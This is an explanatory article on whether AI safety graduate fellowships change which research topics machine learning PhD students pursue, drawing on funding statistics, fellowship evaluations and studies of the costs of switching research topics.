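# Whether graduate fellowships steer machine learning students toward safety research

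## How machine learning PhD students are funded, and what it means to steer them

AI safety fellowships pay students and early-career researchers to study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. This safety research includes alignment (getting systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model as it produces an answer), and testing for dangerous capabilities. Philanthropies and AI companies fund the fellowships in the hope that more machine learning students will take up these subjects. Some fellowships cover most of a PhD, while others last a few months and admit people who have no doctorate and don't plan to get one.

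The fellows' later careers do not by themselves show whether fellowships steer students toward safety research, because students who apply already have some interest in safety, and selection panels pick those who can best demonstrate it. Many of them might have done the same research with other funding. No published study appears to have compared safety fellows with similar applicants who were turned down, so most of the causal evidence comes from science funding in general. Applying that evidence to machine learning requires knowing how PhD students in the field are normally paid.

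### Three ways to pay for a PhD

American PhD students in the sciences mostly live on one of three kinds of support. A research assistant works on a professor's project and receives a stipend from the professor's funds, usually a research grant. A teaching assistant earns a stipend by teaching classes and grading. A fellow receives money that a funder awards to the student by name, usually with no duties in return. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), a student can use an individual fellowship at any university.

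GAO's *STEM*, an April 2026 report from the audit office of the US Congress, makes the same distinction based on who applies. Students themselves apply for direct funding, such as a fellowship. Indirect funding comes from a larger award to a university. For example, a health research agency may pay a professor to carry out a specified project, and the professor hires students to work on it. In academic year 2021, 69 percent of full-time graduate researchers with federal support received it indirectly, through grants.

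A student's funding source affects who chooses the research topic. A research assistant looks for a question within a project that the professor described in a grant application, sometimes years earlier. That work often grows into a dissertation. Grote, Patrick and colleagues (2021), in *STEM doctoral students' skill development*, list the chance to find a dissertation topic among the reasons many people rate research assistantships above teaching. A teaching assistantship leaves the topic open, but it takes time away from research, and the student still needs a supervisor willing to advise on the subject. A fellowship lets the student choose the topic, at least in principle.

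A flexible fellowship does not restrict the student's topic, while a targeted fellowship pays the student only for work on a named subject. Most PhD fellowships in AI safety are targeted.

Fellows may also learn less than research assistants. Grote and colleagues surveyed 719 doctoral students at 35 highly ranked US institutions. Students on external fellowships reported less development than research assistants in research skills, teamwork and project management, mentoring, and communication. One plausible reason is that an assistantship comes with a place in a research group, which a fellowship does not guarantee. But the researchers asked whether the student's main funding source had helped them learn, and a fellow who learned a great deal in a laboratory might well credit the laboratory instead. They also targeted eight disciplines that did not include computer science.

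Good recent figures exist for computer science, but the published tables do not separate out machine learning. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, asks new doctorate holders what mainly paid for their degree. The figures below come from its *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support* and cover the 2,217 computer and information science graduates of 2024 who named a main source.

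| Main source of support | All | US citizens and permanent residents | Temporary visa holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistantship or traineeship | 57.7% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Teaching assistantship | 15.9% | 10.4% | 19.3% |
| Fellowship, scholarship or dissertation grant | 14.9% | 20.0% | 11.4% |
| Own resources | 7.5% | 14.8% | 2.7% |
| Employer or other | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% |

Temporary visa holders made up 1,319 of the 2,217. They relied more on assistantships and less on fellowships than the Americans did, partly because of eligibility rules. The National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship, which according to GAO paid a $37,000 stipend in fiscal years 2023 to 2025, excludes them. A safety fellowship open to all nationalities may therefore replace another fellowship for an American, but it more probably replaces an assistantship for a student on a visa. What it replaces also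 depends on the department. Some machine learning students take their degrees in statistics, and 63.1 percent of the year's mathematics and statistics graduates were supported mainly by teaching.

Few students stay on one kind of support throughout a PhD. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' sources of financial support* counts every source a graduate ever used. In computer science, 85.1 percent had held a research assistantship, 77.0 percent a teaching assistantship and 57.0 percent a fellowship or scholarship. A two-year fellowship therefore changes a student's funding for only part of the PhD, and the student may spend the rest on a supervisor's grant.

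Full fellowships from outside the university are rare. The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys North American computing departments each year and counts the students each department currently supports. In CRA's *Graduate Support*, the US computer science departments that answered in 2025 reported about 8,595 research assistants, 7,046 teaching assistants and 1,154 students on full fellowships. Universities paid for two thirds of those fellowships. Outside funders paid for 392, enough for about 2 percent of the departments' doctoral students.

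Fellows make up 7 percent of students in the CRA count and 15 percent in the NCSES table, probably because departments report only full fellowships in a single year, while graduates report on their whole degree and include scholarships and dissertation grants. NCSES's *Primary source of support for full-time graduate students* also shows that outside private money is scarce. Of the 20,604 full-time doctoral students in computer science in 2024, 61.2 percent depended mainly on their university, 22.5 percent on the federal government, and 4.8 percent on other domestic sources, the category that would include money from companies and charities.

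Fellows also earn more than research or teaching assistants. According to CRA, the median nine-month stipend at US computer science departments in 2025–26 was $34,000 on a full fellowship, about $27,400 for a research assistant and $26,500 for a teaching assistant. Company awards can be much larger. The Google PhD Fellowship provides $85,000 a year for up to two years, according to Michigan State University's *Call for Nominations* (2026), though this must also cover tuition, travel and equipment. A strong student who is turned down for a safety fellowship may have other offers like this one.

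None of these surveys records when students settle on a topic. In US computer science it usually happens gradually. Students join a supervisor's group at admission or during the first year or so, and write their first papers on questions close to the supervisor's own. They defend a formal thesis proposal some years in. Practice varies between departments, and because a machine learning dissertation often combines several papers, the subject can change quite late. An award that arrives before admission can affect the choice of supervisor. By the third year the student already has a supervisor, some publications and a set of skills, so an award can mostly affect what the student does next.

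### Fellowships for safety research

PhD fellowships in AI safety run for several years. The best known are an early one from the funder Open Philanthropy and the Vitalik Buterin fellowship, which covers five years of tuition and a $40,000 annual stipend, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*. A smaller scheme from the Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. In its first round, it offered up to $40,000 a year for living costs, plus tuition where necessary, and renewed each award annually only if the student kept working in the area. The latest awards offer less. According to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, the 14 fellows selected from 240 applications receive budgets for conferences, computing and wellbeing, but only the top-ranked receive living costs, up to $40,000 a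 year for up to three years. Applications for the *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* close on 20 December 2026.

Other programmes place people with a mentor for a few months. MATS, a non-profit that trains safety researchers in Berkeley and London, runs twelve-week cohorts. It offers the January 2027 cohort $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. Fellows can then apply for a further six to twelve months. The Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the company that makes the Claude models, lasts four months and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. It has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, with a stipend, computing and mentors but no access to the company's internal systems.

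Mentors have a large say over the topic in these shorter programmes. Applicants to MATS choose among "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, and Anthropic's fellows choose among projects that mentors pitch. In this respect a short fellowship looks more like a research assistantship than a flexible fellowship. It can fix a student's topic for a few months, but the student may then return to a supervisor whose grant has not changed.

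### Additionality

A fellowship steers a student if the student does something different because of it. The comparison is with the counterfactual: what the same student would have done without the award. For a group of fellows, let p1 be the share who do safety research and p0 the share who would have done it without the fellowship. Then

additionality = p1 − p0

A funder can measure p1 by following up with its fellows. Nobody can observe p0 directly, because every fellow received the fellowship, so researchers have to estimate it from other people.

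Suppose that 80 of 100 fellows end up in safety research, as do 65 of 100 comparable runners-up, the applicants who narrowly missed the award. Then p1 is 0.80, the estimate of p0 is 0.65, and the estimated effect of the fellowship is 15 percentage points. If the award drove nobody out of safety research, 65 of the 80 fellows in the field would have been there anyway. If it drove a few people out, it must have brought in more than 15 others. A funder who took credit for all 80 would overstate the effect more than fivefold.

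Small cohorts make even this calculation imprecise. With 100 people in each group, a 95 percent confidence interval around the 15-point effect runs from about 3 to 27 points. With 14 in each group, the size of the 2026 Cooperative AI cohort, the same percentages would give a margin of roughly 33 points either way, too wide to distinguish the effect from zero.

A student who misses out on one fellowship can usually find other money, and this affects what p0 means. A runner-up may take a research assistantship, a government fellowship or an award from a second safety funder. In the last case, the first award would only have displaced the second funder's money. Two safety funders studying their own awards separately could each find almost no additionality, even if the student would have left the field had both of them closed. Overlap between programmes is easy to find. Of the 14 Cooperative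 AI fellows, two were working at MATS when the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the cohort, another had already been through MATS twice, and a fourth held a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship.

The foundation also chose its fellows partly for their clear commitment to its subject. That makes sense for a funder that wants good work, but it raises p0 along with p1. Researchers call this a selection effect, because fellows already differ from other students before the award begins.

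The date of the count also matters, especially for targeted fellowships. While a targeted award lasts, p1 will be close to 100 percent simply because fellows who change subject lose the money. A count taken some years after the last payment is much more informative.

Even a well-timed count of people covers only part of what a fellowship might do. Four effects are possible, and one award can have several of them:

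- A new topic. A student who would have worked on faster image generation works on interpretability instead. The difference p1 − p0 picks this up directly.
- An earlier start. A student who would have turned to safety after graduating begins in the second year. A count at graduation shows an effect and a count five years later shows none, although the field has gained several years of work.
- More or better work on the same topic. The student would have studied safety in any case, but now spends on research the hours that would have gone to teaching, or can afford larger experiments. Since the number of people in the field stays the same, p1 − p0 misses this entirely.
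- Staying in the field. A student already in safety research would have left after the PhD and does not. Only a long follow-up can detect it.

Low additionality therefore counts against a fellowship meant to recruit new people. A fellowship meant to help committed students work faster could still have succeeded, but its funder would need other evidence of the improvement, such as papers or experiments that similar students could not have produced.

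### Estimating what fellows would have done anyway

The most direct way to estimate p0 is to trace the runners-up for the fellowship and count how many do safety research. They wanted the award and wrote a proposal for it, so they resemble the fellows far more than the average student does. But the panel preferred the winners for reasons that may also predict who stays in the field. If so, this method underestimates p0 and makes the fellowship look more effective than it is.

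Reapplication also makes p0 hard to estimate. MATS encourages rejected applicants to try again and routinely admits people who have applied many times, so a runner-up in one cohort may be a fellow in the next. If researchers keep these people in the comparison group, p0 includes some of the programme's own effect. Excluding them removes the most persistent applicants and makes p0 too low.

Matching compares fellows with other students who share their recorded traits, such as university, year of study, earlier publications and grades. The matched students' outcomes serve as the estimate of p0. This works only if the records include everything that affects both the award and the later career, and they seldom include motivation. Two students can have the same grades and number of papers even though only one of them has spent two years in a safety reading group. Matching fellows to students who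 never applied is especially risky, because applying is itself a sign of interest.

Regression discontinuity uses a cutoff score. If a panel marks applicants out of 100 and funds everyone at 70 or above, those with 69 and those with 71 should be nearly alike, separated by a little luck. Researchers plot the share who later do safety research against the score and fit a line on each side of the cutoff. The jump between the two lines at 70 is the estimated effect, and the height of the unfunded applicants' line at 70 estimates p0. The method fails if panel members nudge their favourites over the cutoff. It also needs many applicants near the cutoff, and the estimate applies only to them. It doesn't show the effect on the best applicants, who might have gone into safety regardless or might have had the most tempting offers elsewhere.

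Some safety programmes have no usable cutoff. MATS makes its final offers by combining mentors' rankings of applicants with applicants' rankings of research streams, so no single score separates applicants who get offers from those who don't. Its empirical track sets standardised assessments at an earlier stage. If MATS uses a fixed pass mark there, it could support the design, but the jump in outcomes at that mark would measure the effect of reaching the mentors' review, and only some of the applicants who reach it receive an offer.

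An instrumental variable is something that changes a person's chance of winning an award but does not otherwise affect their career. One candidate is the random assignment of reviewers. In another invented example, 30 percent of applicants who draw a lenient reviewer win, compared with 10 percent of those who draw a strict one. Later, 56 percent of the first group and 53 percent of the second do safety research. Dividing the 3-point difference in outcomes by the 20-point difference in awards gives an estimated effect of 15 percentage points per award. This estimate applies only to applicants whose result depended on the reviewer, and it can mislead if the instrument affects careers by another route. A funder's budget would be a poor instrument because budgets tend to grow in years when safety is in the news and students are turning to it anyway. An instrument that barely changes the chance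 of winning is also useless, because dividing by a very small number magnifies every error.

Lotteries avoid most of these problems. The panel sets aside the weak applications and draws the winners at random from the rest, so winners and losers differ only by chance and the losers' outcomes estimate p0 without any adjustment. Funders have to be willing to choose among good candidates at random, and they need many candidates. With 14 winners and 14 losers a year, it would take ten years of draws to bring the margin in the first invented example down to about 10 points. Researchers also have to find the losers years later, when those who have left the field have the least reason to reply. If only the losers still in safety research answer, the estimate of p0 will be too high and the fellowship will look less effective than it was.

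Even a perfect lottery shows the effect of winning rather than losing, which is slightly different from the effect of having the fellowship at all. Every applicant has to think about safety research and perhaps write a proposal on it. Some losers will carry out their proposals anyway, which hides part of the programme's effect. Others may take the rejection as a judgement on their prospects and give up, making the effect look larger than it is.

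## Whether fellowship money frees students from their supervisor's agenda

Suppose a first-year PhD student wants to work on interpretability but is paid as a research assistant from a professor's medical imaging grant. Time spent on interpretability is paid for by the grant but doesn't advance its project. The professor can reasonably refuse, and the student has little to bargain with.

A fellowship removes a supervisor's main reason for refusing a student's topic. The student costs the grant nothing, and a supervisor who rejects the topic risks losing them to a colleague. The student can stay and change topic, or move to a professor who already works on interpretability and no longer needs spare grant money to take them on. The supervisor may benefit too. Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) suggest in *Training across the academy* that a professor who has fewer stipends to fund can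 spend less time on grant applications and more on research with students.

Fellowship money changes a student's topic only if the student wanted a different one. Many students join a group because they like what it does, and they would do the same work whoever paid them. A targeted fellowship replaces the grant's topic with the funder's, so the student still needs a supervisor who will accept that topic.

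### What still ties the student to the supervisor

Supervisors provide advice as well as money, and a fellow who leaves the supervisor's area has to find that advice elsewhere. A specialist in medical imaging, for example, may not notice that an interpretability experiment has a flaw, or that another group published the same result last year. One fellowship winner surveyed by Graddy-Reed and colleagues had proposed work that the department did not support, and felt isolated.

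Machine learning experiments also need computing, which a stipend does not cover. In 2021 the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship provided $34,000 a year to the student and $12,000 a year to the university, for three years. Neither sum was a research budget, so a fellow who needed many graphics processors would usually have had to use the supervisor's. Some students consider research support when choosing between awards. Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, asked 50 people why they had turned down awards made between 2009 and 2011. About half mentioned another fellowship with better support for expenses such as research and travel. Safety fellowships that include a computing budget make students less dependent on their supervisors.

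The supervisor's help also matters after the award ends. Graduates applying for research jobs usually need a letter from their supervisor, who can say most about work in the supervisor's own area and whose contacts are mostly in that area. National Science Foundation fellows have three years of support to use within five, so a student who expects to need the supervisor's grant in the fourth year has a reason to stay fairly close to its topic in the second.

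Many students want to publish with their supervisors anyway. Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, followed 3,401 computer scientists who kept publishing for at least five years after their doctorates, and grouped them by how quickly they stopped writing papers with their supervisors. The 57 percent who stopped almost at once had written about half of their doctoral papers with the supervisor. The 9 percent who carried on had written a larger share with the supervisor (69 percent), and their supervisors' h-indexes (a combined measure of papers and citations) were 9 to 10 percent higher. Students may find it harder to leave a prominent supervisor, but supervisors may also become prominent partly because former students keep publishing with them. The sample probably excludes many people who went into industry,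 since they are more likely to stop publishing.

### Winners and runners-up of the National Science Foundation fellowship

The National Science Foundation publishes the names of its fellowship winners and of applicants who receive an "honorable mention". Reviewers considered the latter group worthy of support, but they receive no money. Graddy-Reed and colleagues assumed that most of them then relied on research or teaching assistantships, and their survey supported this. Comparing the two groups is therefore fairly close to comparing a flexible fellowship with the usual alternative.

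The researchers studied awards made from 1995 to 2005. They matched winners to honorable mentions of the same gender who studied the same field at the same graduate university, came from a similar type of undergraduate college and applied at about the same time. In a second round of matching, they accounted for earlier publications and the supervisor's gender. The final sample had 1,836 winners and 1,842 honorable mentions. The researchers tracked both groups from five years before the award to ten years after it.

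The table gives their main estimates for careers and for publishing with the supervisor. The 95 percent intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the award (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the PhD | +2.5 | 0.7 to 4.3 |
| First job: postdoctoral position | +5.7 | 2.2 to 9.2 |
| First job: academic research position | +4.3 | 0.6 to 8.0 |
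| First job: tenure-track position | −1.0 | −3.4 to 1.4 |
| First job: any research position | −1.2 | −3.7 to 1.3 |
| Any publication with the supervisor | +4.2 | 2.0 to 6.4 |
| Supervisor's share of the student's publications | +0.3 | −6.0 to 6.6 |

The award moved some people into academic research for their first job, mostly as postdocs. It had no detectable effect on whether they did any research at all, as 86 percent of the sample did. However, Blume-Kohout and Adhikari found that among biomedical students, research assistants were more likely than fellows to enter research careers.

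Winners also published somewhat more. The award added about 0.7 publications to a student's running total, averaged over the following ten years, counting conference papers, books and chapters as well as journal articles. This count suits computer science better than the study's main measure, journal articles alone, because computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. Articles by winners received about 4.5 more citations each, and winners' networks of co-authors grew by about a fifth. But the award had no detectable effect on the number of publications by the most prolific tenth of students.

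Winners were more likely to publish with their supervisors at least once, whereas they should have published with them less if the money had freed them from their supervisors. Graddy-Reed and colleagues then looked at 885 students whose supervisors had trained both a winner and an honorable mention, which removes differences between supervisors. In this group, the award raised the chance of a joint publication by 7.4 percentage points. The supervisor's share of the student's publications fell by 4.3 percentage points, but the standard error was 6.2, so this could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that the fellowship does not disrupt the apprenticeship between student and supervisor.

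That conclusion is reasonable for working relationships, but co-authorship is weak evidence of who chose the topic. In many laboratory sciences, the head of the group is listed as an author on nearly every paper it produces, whoever had the idea. In the sample, 78 percent of students in the life sciences published with their supervisors, compared with 34 percent in psychology and the social sciences, a gap that has more to do with custom than with who chose the question. A student can also lead a supervisor into a new subject while still publishing with them. One supervisor told the researchers that a student's fellowship had been an opportunity "to branch out my research in a new direction". Winners also publish more papers overall, so they have more chances to write at least one with their supervisor.

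The winners' own accounts bear more directly on whether the money frees students. In 2019 the researchers surveyed a random sample of past applicants, and 114 students answered an open question about the programme. The researchers classed 63 percent of these answers as positive and 7 percent as negative. One winner called the award "key in allowing me to choose my own research directions in grad school", and used the time to develop a large model. Another valued the freedom to work across disciplines, and a third said the award had allowed riskier research and helped secure a faculty post.

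The answers from honorable mentions complicate this. One said that applying had helped clarify their research interests, so the programme may have influenced people it did not fund. Another was glad not to have won, because raising their own money had made them independent. The respondents were also recalling events from 14 to 24 years earlier, and people who had benefited from the fellowship may have been more likely to reply.

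Selection remains a problem even after matching. The reviewers read each applicant's research statement, personal statement and reference letters, but Graddy-Reed and colleagues could not use any of these. A student with a clear idea and the confidence to pursue it probably writes a better application, and would probably have had more say over their topic with any kind of funding.

The programme uses reviewers' ratings to sort its best applicants into two groups. Honorable mentions all come from the lower group, but counts by Bartolone and colleagues imply that 54 percent of fellows from 1994 to 2004 came from the top one. The public lists do not give the ratings, so Graddy-Reed and colleagues could not exclude these fellows. They also dropped anyone who received an honorable mention one year and won in another, which removed some of the most persistent runners-up. Both problems probably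 make the award look more effective than it was.

### Asking students how free they were

Bartolone and colleagues, who carried out the programme's official evaluation, could see the ratings. Their 2012 survey covered 7,014 fellows and 3,199 honorable mentions from the award years 1994 to 2011, with a response rate of 78 percent. To estimate the fellowship's effects, they compared winners with losers in the lower of the two rating groups only. They gave more weight to winners whose backgrounds resembled those of typical losers, and vice versa.

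In the survey, fellows reported more opportunity to choose their own research projects than honorable mentions did. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations, which places the average fellow above 54 percent of honorable mentions, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The evaluators found no significant effect on how easily students thought they could change department (−0.05) or supervisor (+0.02), or on whether they had changed their field of study (−0.06). In a supplementary model that allowed for differences between universities and demographic groups, they did find a small positive effect on the perceived ease of changing supervisor (+0.13).

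Fellows felt slightly freer to choose projects, though this may only have meant picking among questions that interested their supervisor. There is little sign that they changed direction. Only 7.8 percent of fellows from 1994 to 1998 had changed field, as had 4.6 percent of those from 2009 to 2011, many of whom were still studying. But this measure probably misses moves within a field, such as a machine learning student's switch from image generation to interpretability, which is the sort of move a safety funder hopes for.

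Along with the extra freedom, fellows reported slightly less training in research, teaching, industry and policy, by 0.10 standard deviations, and fewer opportunities to take part in research through training, by about the same amount. Grote and colleagues also found lower skill development among students on external fellowships. Faculty and administrators told the evaluators that fellows missed out on working as research assistants on larger projects, except in departments where every student joins a laboratory. Most machine learning students join a group of some kind, so the loss may be smaller for them.

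The evaluation also supports part of the career evidence. Fellows were more likely than applicants who received honorable mentions to finish a PhD within ten years, but the fellows who finished did not do so faster. After graduate school, fellows published more papers and won more grants.

### Comparing theses with supervisors' papers

A more direct way to study students' research topics is to compare what students and supervisors write. Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin (2024), in *Research independence*, studied 42,630 science and engineering students who received doctorates in France between 2004 and 2013. They used a computer to compare each thesis abstract with the abstracts of papers the supervisor published from three years before the defence to one year after it, 295,596 abstracts in total.

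A neural network turned each abstract into a list of 100 numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings had similar vectors. The researchers measured the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They then found the supervisor's paper that most resembled the thesis and defined

independence = 1 − (highest similarity between the thesis and any of the supervisor's papers)

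One professor in the data supervised a thesis on the buckling of pressurized tubes and another on marine growth, the organisms that collect on boats and oil platforms. The professor's closest paper to both was about inflatable tubes. Its similarity was 0.942 to the first thesis and 0.848 to the second, giving independence scores of 0.058 and 0.152. The second score is about two standard deviations above the average. The student who worked on pressurized tubes had co-written a different paper with the professor, but it resembled the thesis less than the inflatable-tube paper did, so co-authorship does not always identify the supervisor's work that is closest in topic to a student's thesis.

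Compared with students who published nothing during the PhD, those who published without their supervisor scored on average 0.37 standard deviations higher on independence, and those who published with their supervisor scored 0.48 lower. Students of highly cited supervisors with many collaborators were less independent, as were older students, foreign students, and women, especially women with female supervisors. Students with a second supervisor were slightly more independent. Part of the pattern comes from how independence is measured, since a supervisor with many papers is more likely to have one that happens to resemble the thesis.

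More independent students were a little more likely to stay in academia. Students one standard deviation more independent were one percentage point more likely to start an academic career, which 49 percent of the sample did. Most of the difference was between the least independent quarter of students and everyone else. Among those who stayed, the same difference in independence was associated with 0.13 more articles over five years, but about 8 percent fewer citations per article and a 1.3-percentage-point lower chance of a job abroad. Patsali and colleagues suggest that students who leave their supervisor's subject also lose the benefit of the supervisor's reputation and contacts.

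Patsali and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Shibayama of 791 doctoral students in Japanese life science laboratories. Students with more independent topics received more credit for their results and were more likely to pursue academic careers. With Yoshioka-Kobayashi, Shibayama later found that 188 students whose training encouraged them to explore original topics were more independent after graduation. Shibayama's explanation is that a closely directed student produces results for the supervisor quickly but gets little practice at finding questions or running projects.

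None of this shows that independence causes an academic career, or that money causes independence. The French results are correlations, and students' career ambitions alone could produce them. Roach and Sauermann found that students who prefer academic careers tend to prefer choosing their own subjects. Such students would score high on independence and stay in academia even if neither affected the other.

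The score also measures how far a student's work is from the supervisor's papers, not how freely the student chose the subject. A supervisor who wants to open a new line of research may assign it to a student, who will then look independent. A student who seeks out an interpretability supervisor in order to write a thesis on that subject will look dependent despite having chosen it freely. If fellowships help students reach supervisors who already work on their chosen subject, they could lower the average score.

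Patsali and colleagues measured topic but had no data on students' funding, while Graddy-Reed and colleagues knew who had won funding but did not measure topic. A better test would compare the theses of fellows and runners-up with papers their supervisors had published before the students arrived. Using only those earlier papers would avoid counting a student as dependent when the supervisor had followed the student to a new subject. Comparing each thesis with the student's original proposal would also help show which students had done the research they planned.

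### When the award arrives

Fellowship money may affect which supervisor a student chooses more than it affects relations with a supervisor the student already has. If so, it matters a lot when the student wins the award. Under the National Science Foundation's 2012 rules, final-year undergraduates and first- and second-year graduate students could apply, and winners could take the money to another university. An undergraduate who won could therefore look for a supervisor with three years of funding already secured, and could approach professors who had no grant money to spare.

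Many students choose a supervisor when they choose a programme. In the survey by Bartolone and colleagues, 72 percent of fellows from 2009 to 2011 agreed that they had picked their programme partly to work with a specific faculty member, compared with 59 percent of fellows from 1994 to 1998. An award that arrives before this decision can affect the expertise, computing and contacts a student will have for the whole PhD, because these come with the supervisor.

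An award in the third year is more likely to pay for the project already under way, which would be hard to give up. The award may also help the supervisor's agenda by freeing grant money to hire another assistant. Administrators told the evaluators that National Science Foundation fellowships freed funds for other students.

Early awards have drawbacks too. Undergraduates know less about research, and some will choose a supervisor for prestige or change their minds about the subject within a year. By contrast, a third-year student who has concluded that their current topic is a dead end may already know exactly how they would use the money. Students who apply for a safety fellowship before starting a PhD may also be the most committed, and many of them would have looked for a safety supervisor anyway.

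The American studies can't settle the matter, because their methods miss much of the effect an early award might have. Graddy-Reed and colleagues matched winners to honorable mentions in the same department, so their comparison would not show whether the fellowship had enabled someone to enter a different department. Their comparison of students with the same supervisor can't detect any effect on the choice of supervisor. The small effects on freedom therefore mainly describe what the money does for students after they have entered a department and chosen a supervisor.

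Researchers could test the timing argument by comparing the supervisors chosen by winners and runners-up who applied as undergraduates, then doing the same for people who applied in their second year. If the argument is right, the difference should be larger in the undergraduate group. A safety funder convinced by the argument could announce awards before applicants have to accept a university's offer. An award made a few months later could still affect the choice of supervisor in departments where students join a group during their first year.

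## What it costs to change a researcher's topic

Even a student who is free to choose a supervisor gives something up by moving to a new topic. A machine learning student who leaves medical imaging for interpretability has to read a new literature, write new code and go some months without a paper, and may have liked medical imaging more. If a funder offers money to study interpretability, a student who already works on it has more reason to apply than one who would have to switch, because they give up nothing, and they will probably have the stronger application.

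In a hypothetical example, a targeted fellowship pays $10,000 a year more than an assistantship. Ten students already work on its topic, five work on related topics and would switch for an extra $5,000 a year, and two work on distant topics and would switch for an extra $30,000. If the funder accepts everyone who applies, it gets fifteen fellows for an extra $150,000 a year, but only five of them change topics, at $30,000 per change. To attract the last two students, it must triple the premium to $30,000, and because it can't tell who would have come for less, it pays all seventeen the higher rate. This adds $360,000 a year, or $180,000 for each of the two additional students, which is six times the premium each would have accepted.

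### Calls for proposals at the National Institutes of Health

The most direct estimate of what it costs to change a scientist's topic comes from biomedical research. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied what happened when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered money for particular topics. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose whatever health research they like, but it also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for a stated subject, such as new technologies for studying the microbes in the human body. Staff told Myers that they used these requests to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants, so the subjects were probably ones that scientists had tended to avoid. Scientists who disliked the subject could still apply to the open competition, much as a student who ignores a safety fellowship can still work as a research assistant.

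Myers measured how close each scientist already was to each request by comparing its text with the scientist's earlier papers. The comparison used the algorithm that suggests related articles on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For two documents a and b, it computes

similarity(a, b) = sum over all topics of (weight of the topic in a × weight of the topic in b)

A topic's weight in a document rises with how often the document mentions it and falls with how common the topic is across the database. Two papers that repeatedly mention the same rare virus therefore score as much more similar than two that both mention cells.

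Myers's data covered about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a request, and the average chance that the scientist would apply was about 1 in 1,800. In one of the models in the online appendix, raising the similarity between the scientist's work and the request by one standard deviation increased this chance by 0.16 percentage points, about three times the average chance. Raising the total money on offer by one standard deviation increased it by only 0.02 points. The response came mostly from the few scientists whose work almost matched the request. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

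That comparison understates the effect of money, because scientists expect a request offering more money to attract more competitors. To correct for this, Myers first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and money. Myers then added up everyone else's chances to estimate how many rivals each scientist could expect, and included that number in a second model of the decision to apply. The estimated effect of money rose by about 70 percent, but similarity still had about four times as much influence. In other versions of the model with similarly scaled variables, the ratio ranged from about three to six.

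A fourfold increase in expected funding roughly offset scientists' reluctance to take on a project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. In the 2024 lecture *The Economics of Science*, Myers put the elasticity at about 0.1, meaning that 10 percent more money changes similarity by about 1 percent. The draft abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) put the price of changing direction at an extra $1 million a year, but the published abstract does not include that figure.

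One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Three possible next projects would all count as virology, though each is about one standard deviation further away than the last. They are a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

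Award sizes are further evidence of this barrier. If scientists could change topic without difficulty, they would keep moving to the requests until these paid no better than the open competition. But first-year awards under requests were about 9 percent larger than open awards in the same research area and period, and about 22 percent larger when Myers compared awards made to the same scientist. Some of the extra money may compensate for things scientists disliked about the requests other than the topic.

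Myers's lecture reports that scientists who changed direction tended to stay with their new topics, and that winning a targeted grant altered a scientist's trajectory significantly. Earlier drafts were less encouraging. In the one described in the American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, many scientists went back to their old interests. Persistence makes sense if most of the effort of changing topics comes at the start, since going back would require a similar effort again. A short award could then have a lasting effect, provided it is large enough to make a scientist switch.

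The published article also suggests that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost, because the scientists who pursue them are more productive. A funder that mainly wants good papers on a subject might be satisfied with this, even if most of the authors already worked on something close to that subject.

Proposals may also change more than the research does. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared descriptions of health projects funded by the European Union and NIH with the papers that came out of them. It found that strategic funding clearly reshaped the projects but had more moderate effects on the publications. Applicants can describe much of their existing work in a funder's vocabulary, so a safety funder would probably overestimate its influence if it judged by the proposals it received.

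### The penalty for moving

A researcher who accepts the money may still do less successful work on the new topic. Hill, Yin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) called this the "pivot penalty", where a pivot is a move away from one's earlier research. They analysed more than 25 million papers published over 45 years, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025).

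To measure a pivot, the researchers listed the journals that a paper cited and compared them with the journals cited in the author's recent work:

pivot = 1 − (cosine similarity between the two lists of cited journals)

Pivot size is scored from 0, for an author who cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, to 1, for an author who cites entirely different journals. About 7 percent of the papers with the smallest pivots reached the top 5 percent for citations in their field and year, compared with about 2 percent of those with the largest.

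The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over time. It also held among papers on Covid-19, despite enormous interest in the subject. Researchers who moved further from their earlier work to study the virus did worse than those who moved less.

Hill and colleagues found the penalty at different career stages and among papers with and without grant support. This is discouraging for a funder that hopes a stipend will make up for inexperience, but it doesn't show that funding is useless to researchers who change topics. Nobody assigned the grants at random, and funded researchers who make large pivots may be attempting harder problems than unfunded researchers who do so. The career-stage comparison also leaves out students who have not yet published, because they have no earlier papers to pivot from.

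Citations are also a poor measure of a paper's value to a safety funder. A paper that finds a dangerous flaw in a method may interest only a few specialists for years. But fewer citations or publications still hurt the student, because employers look at both.

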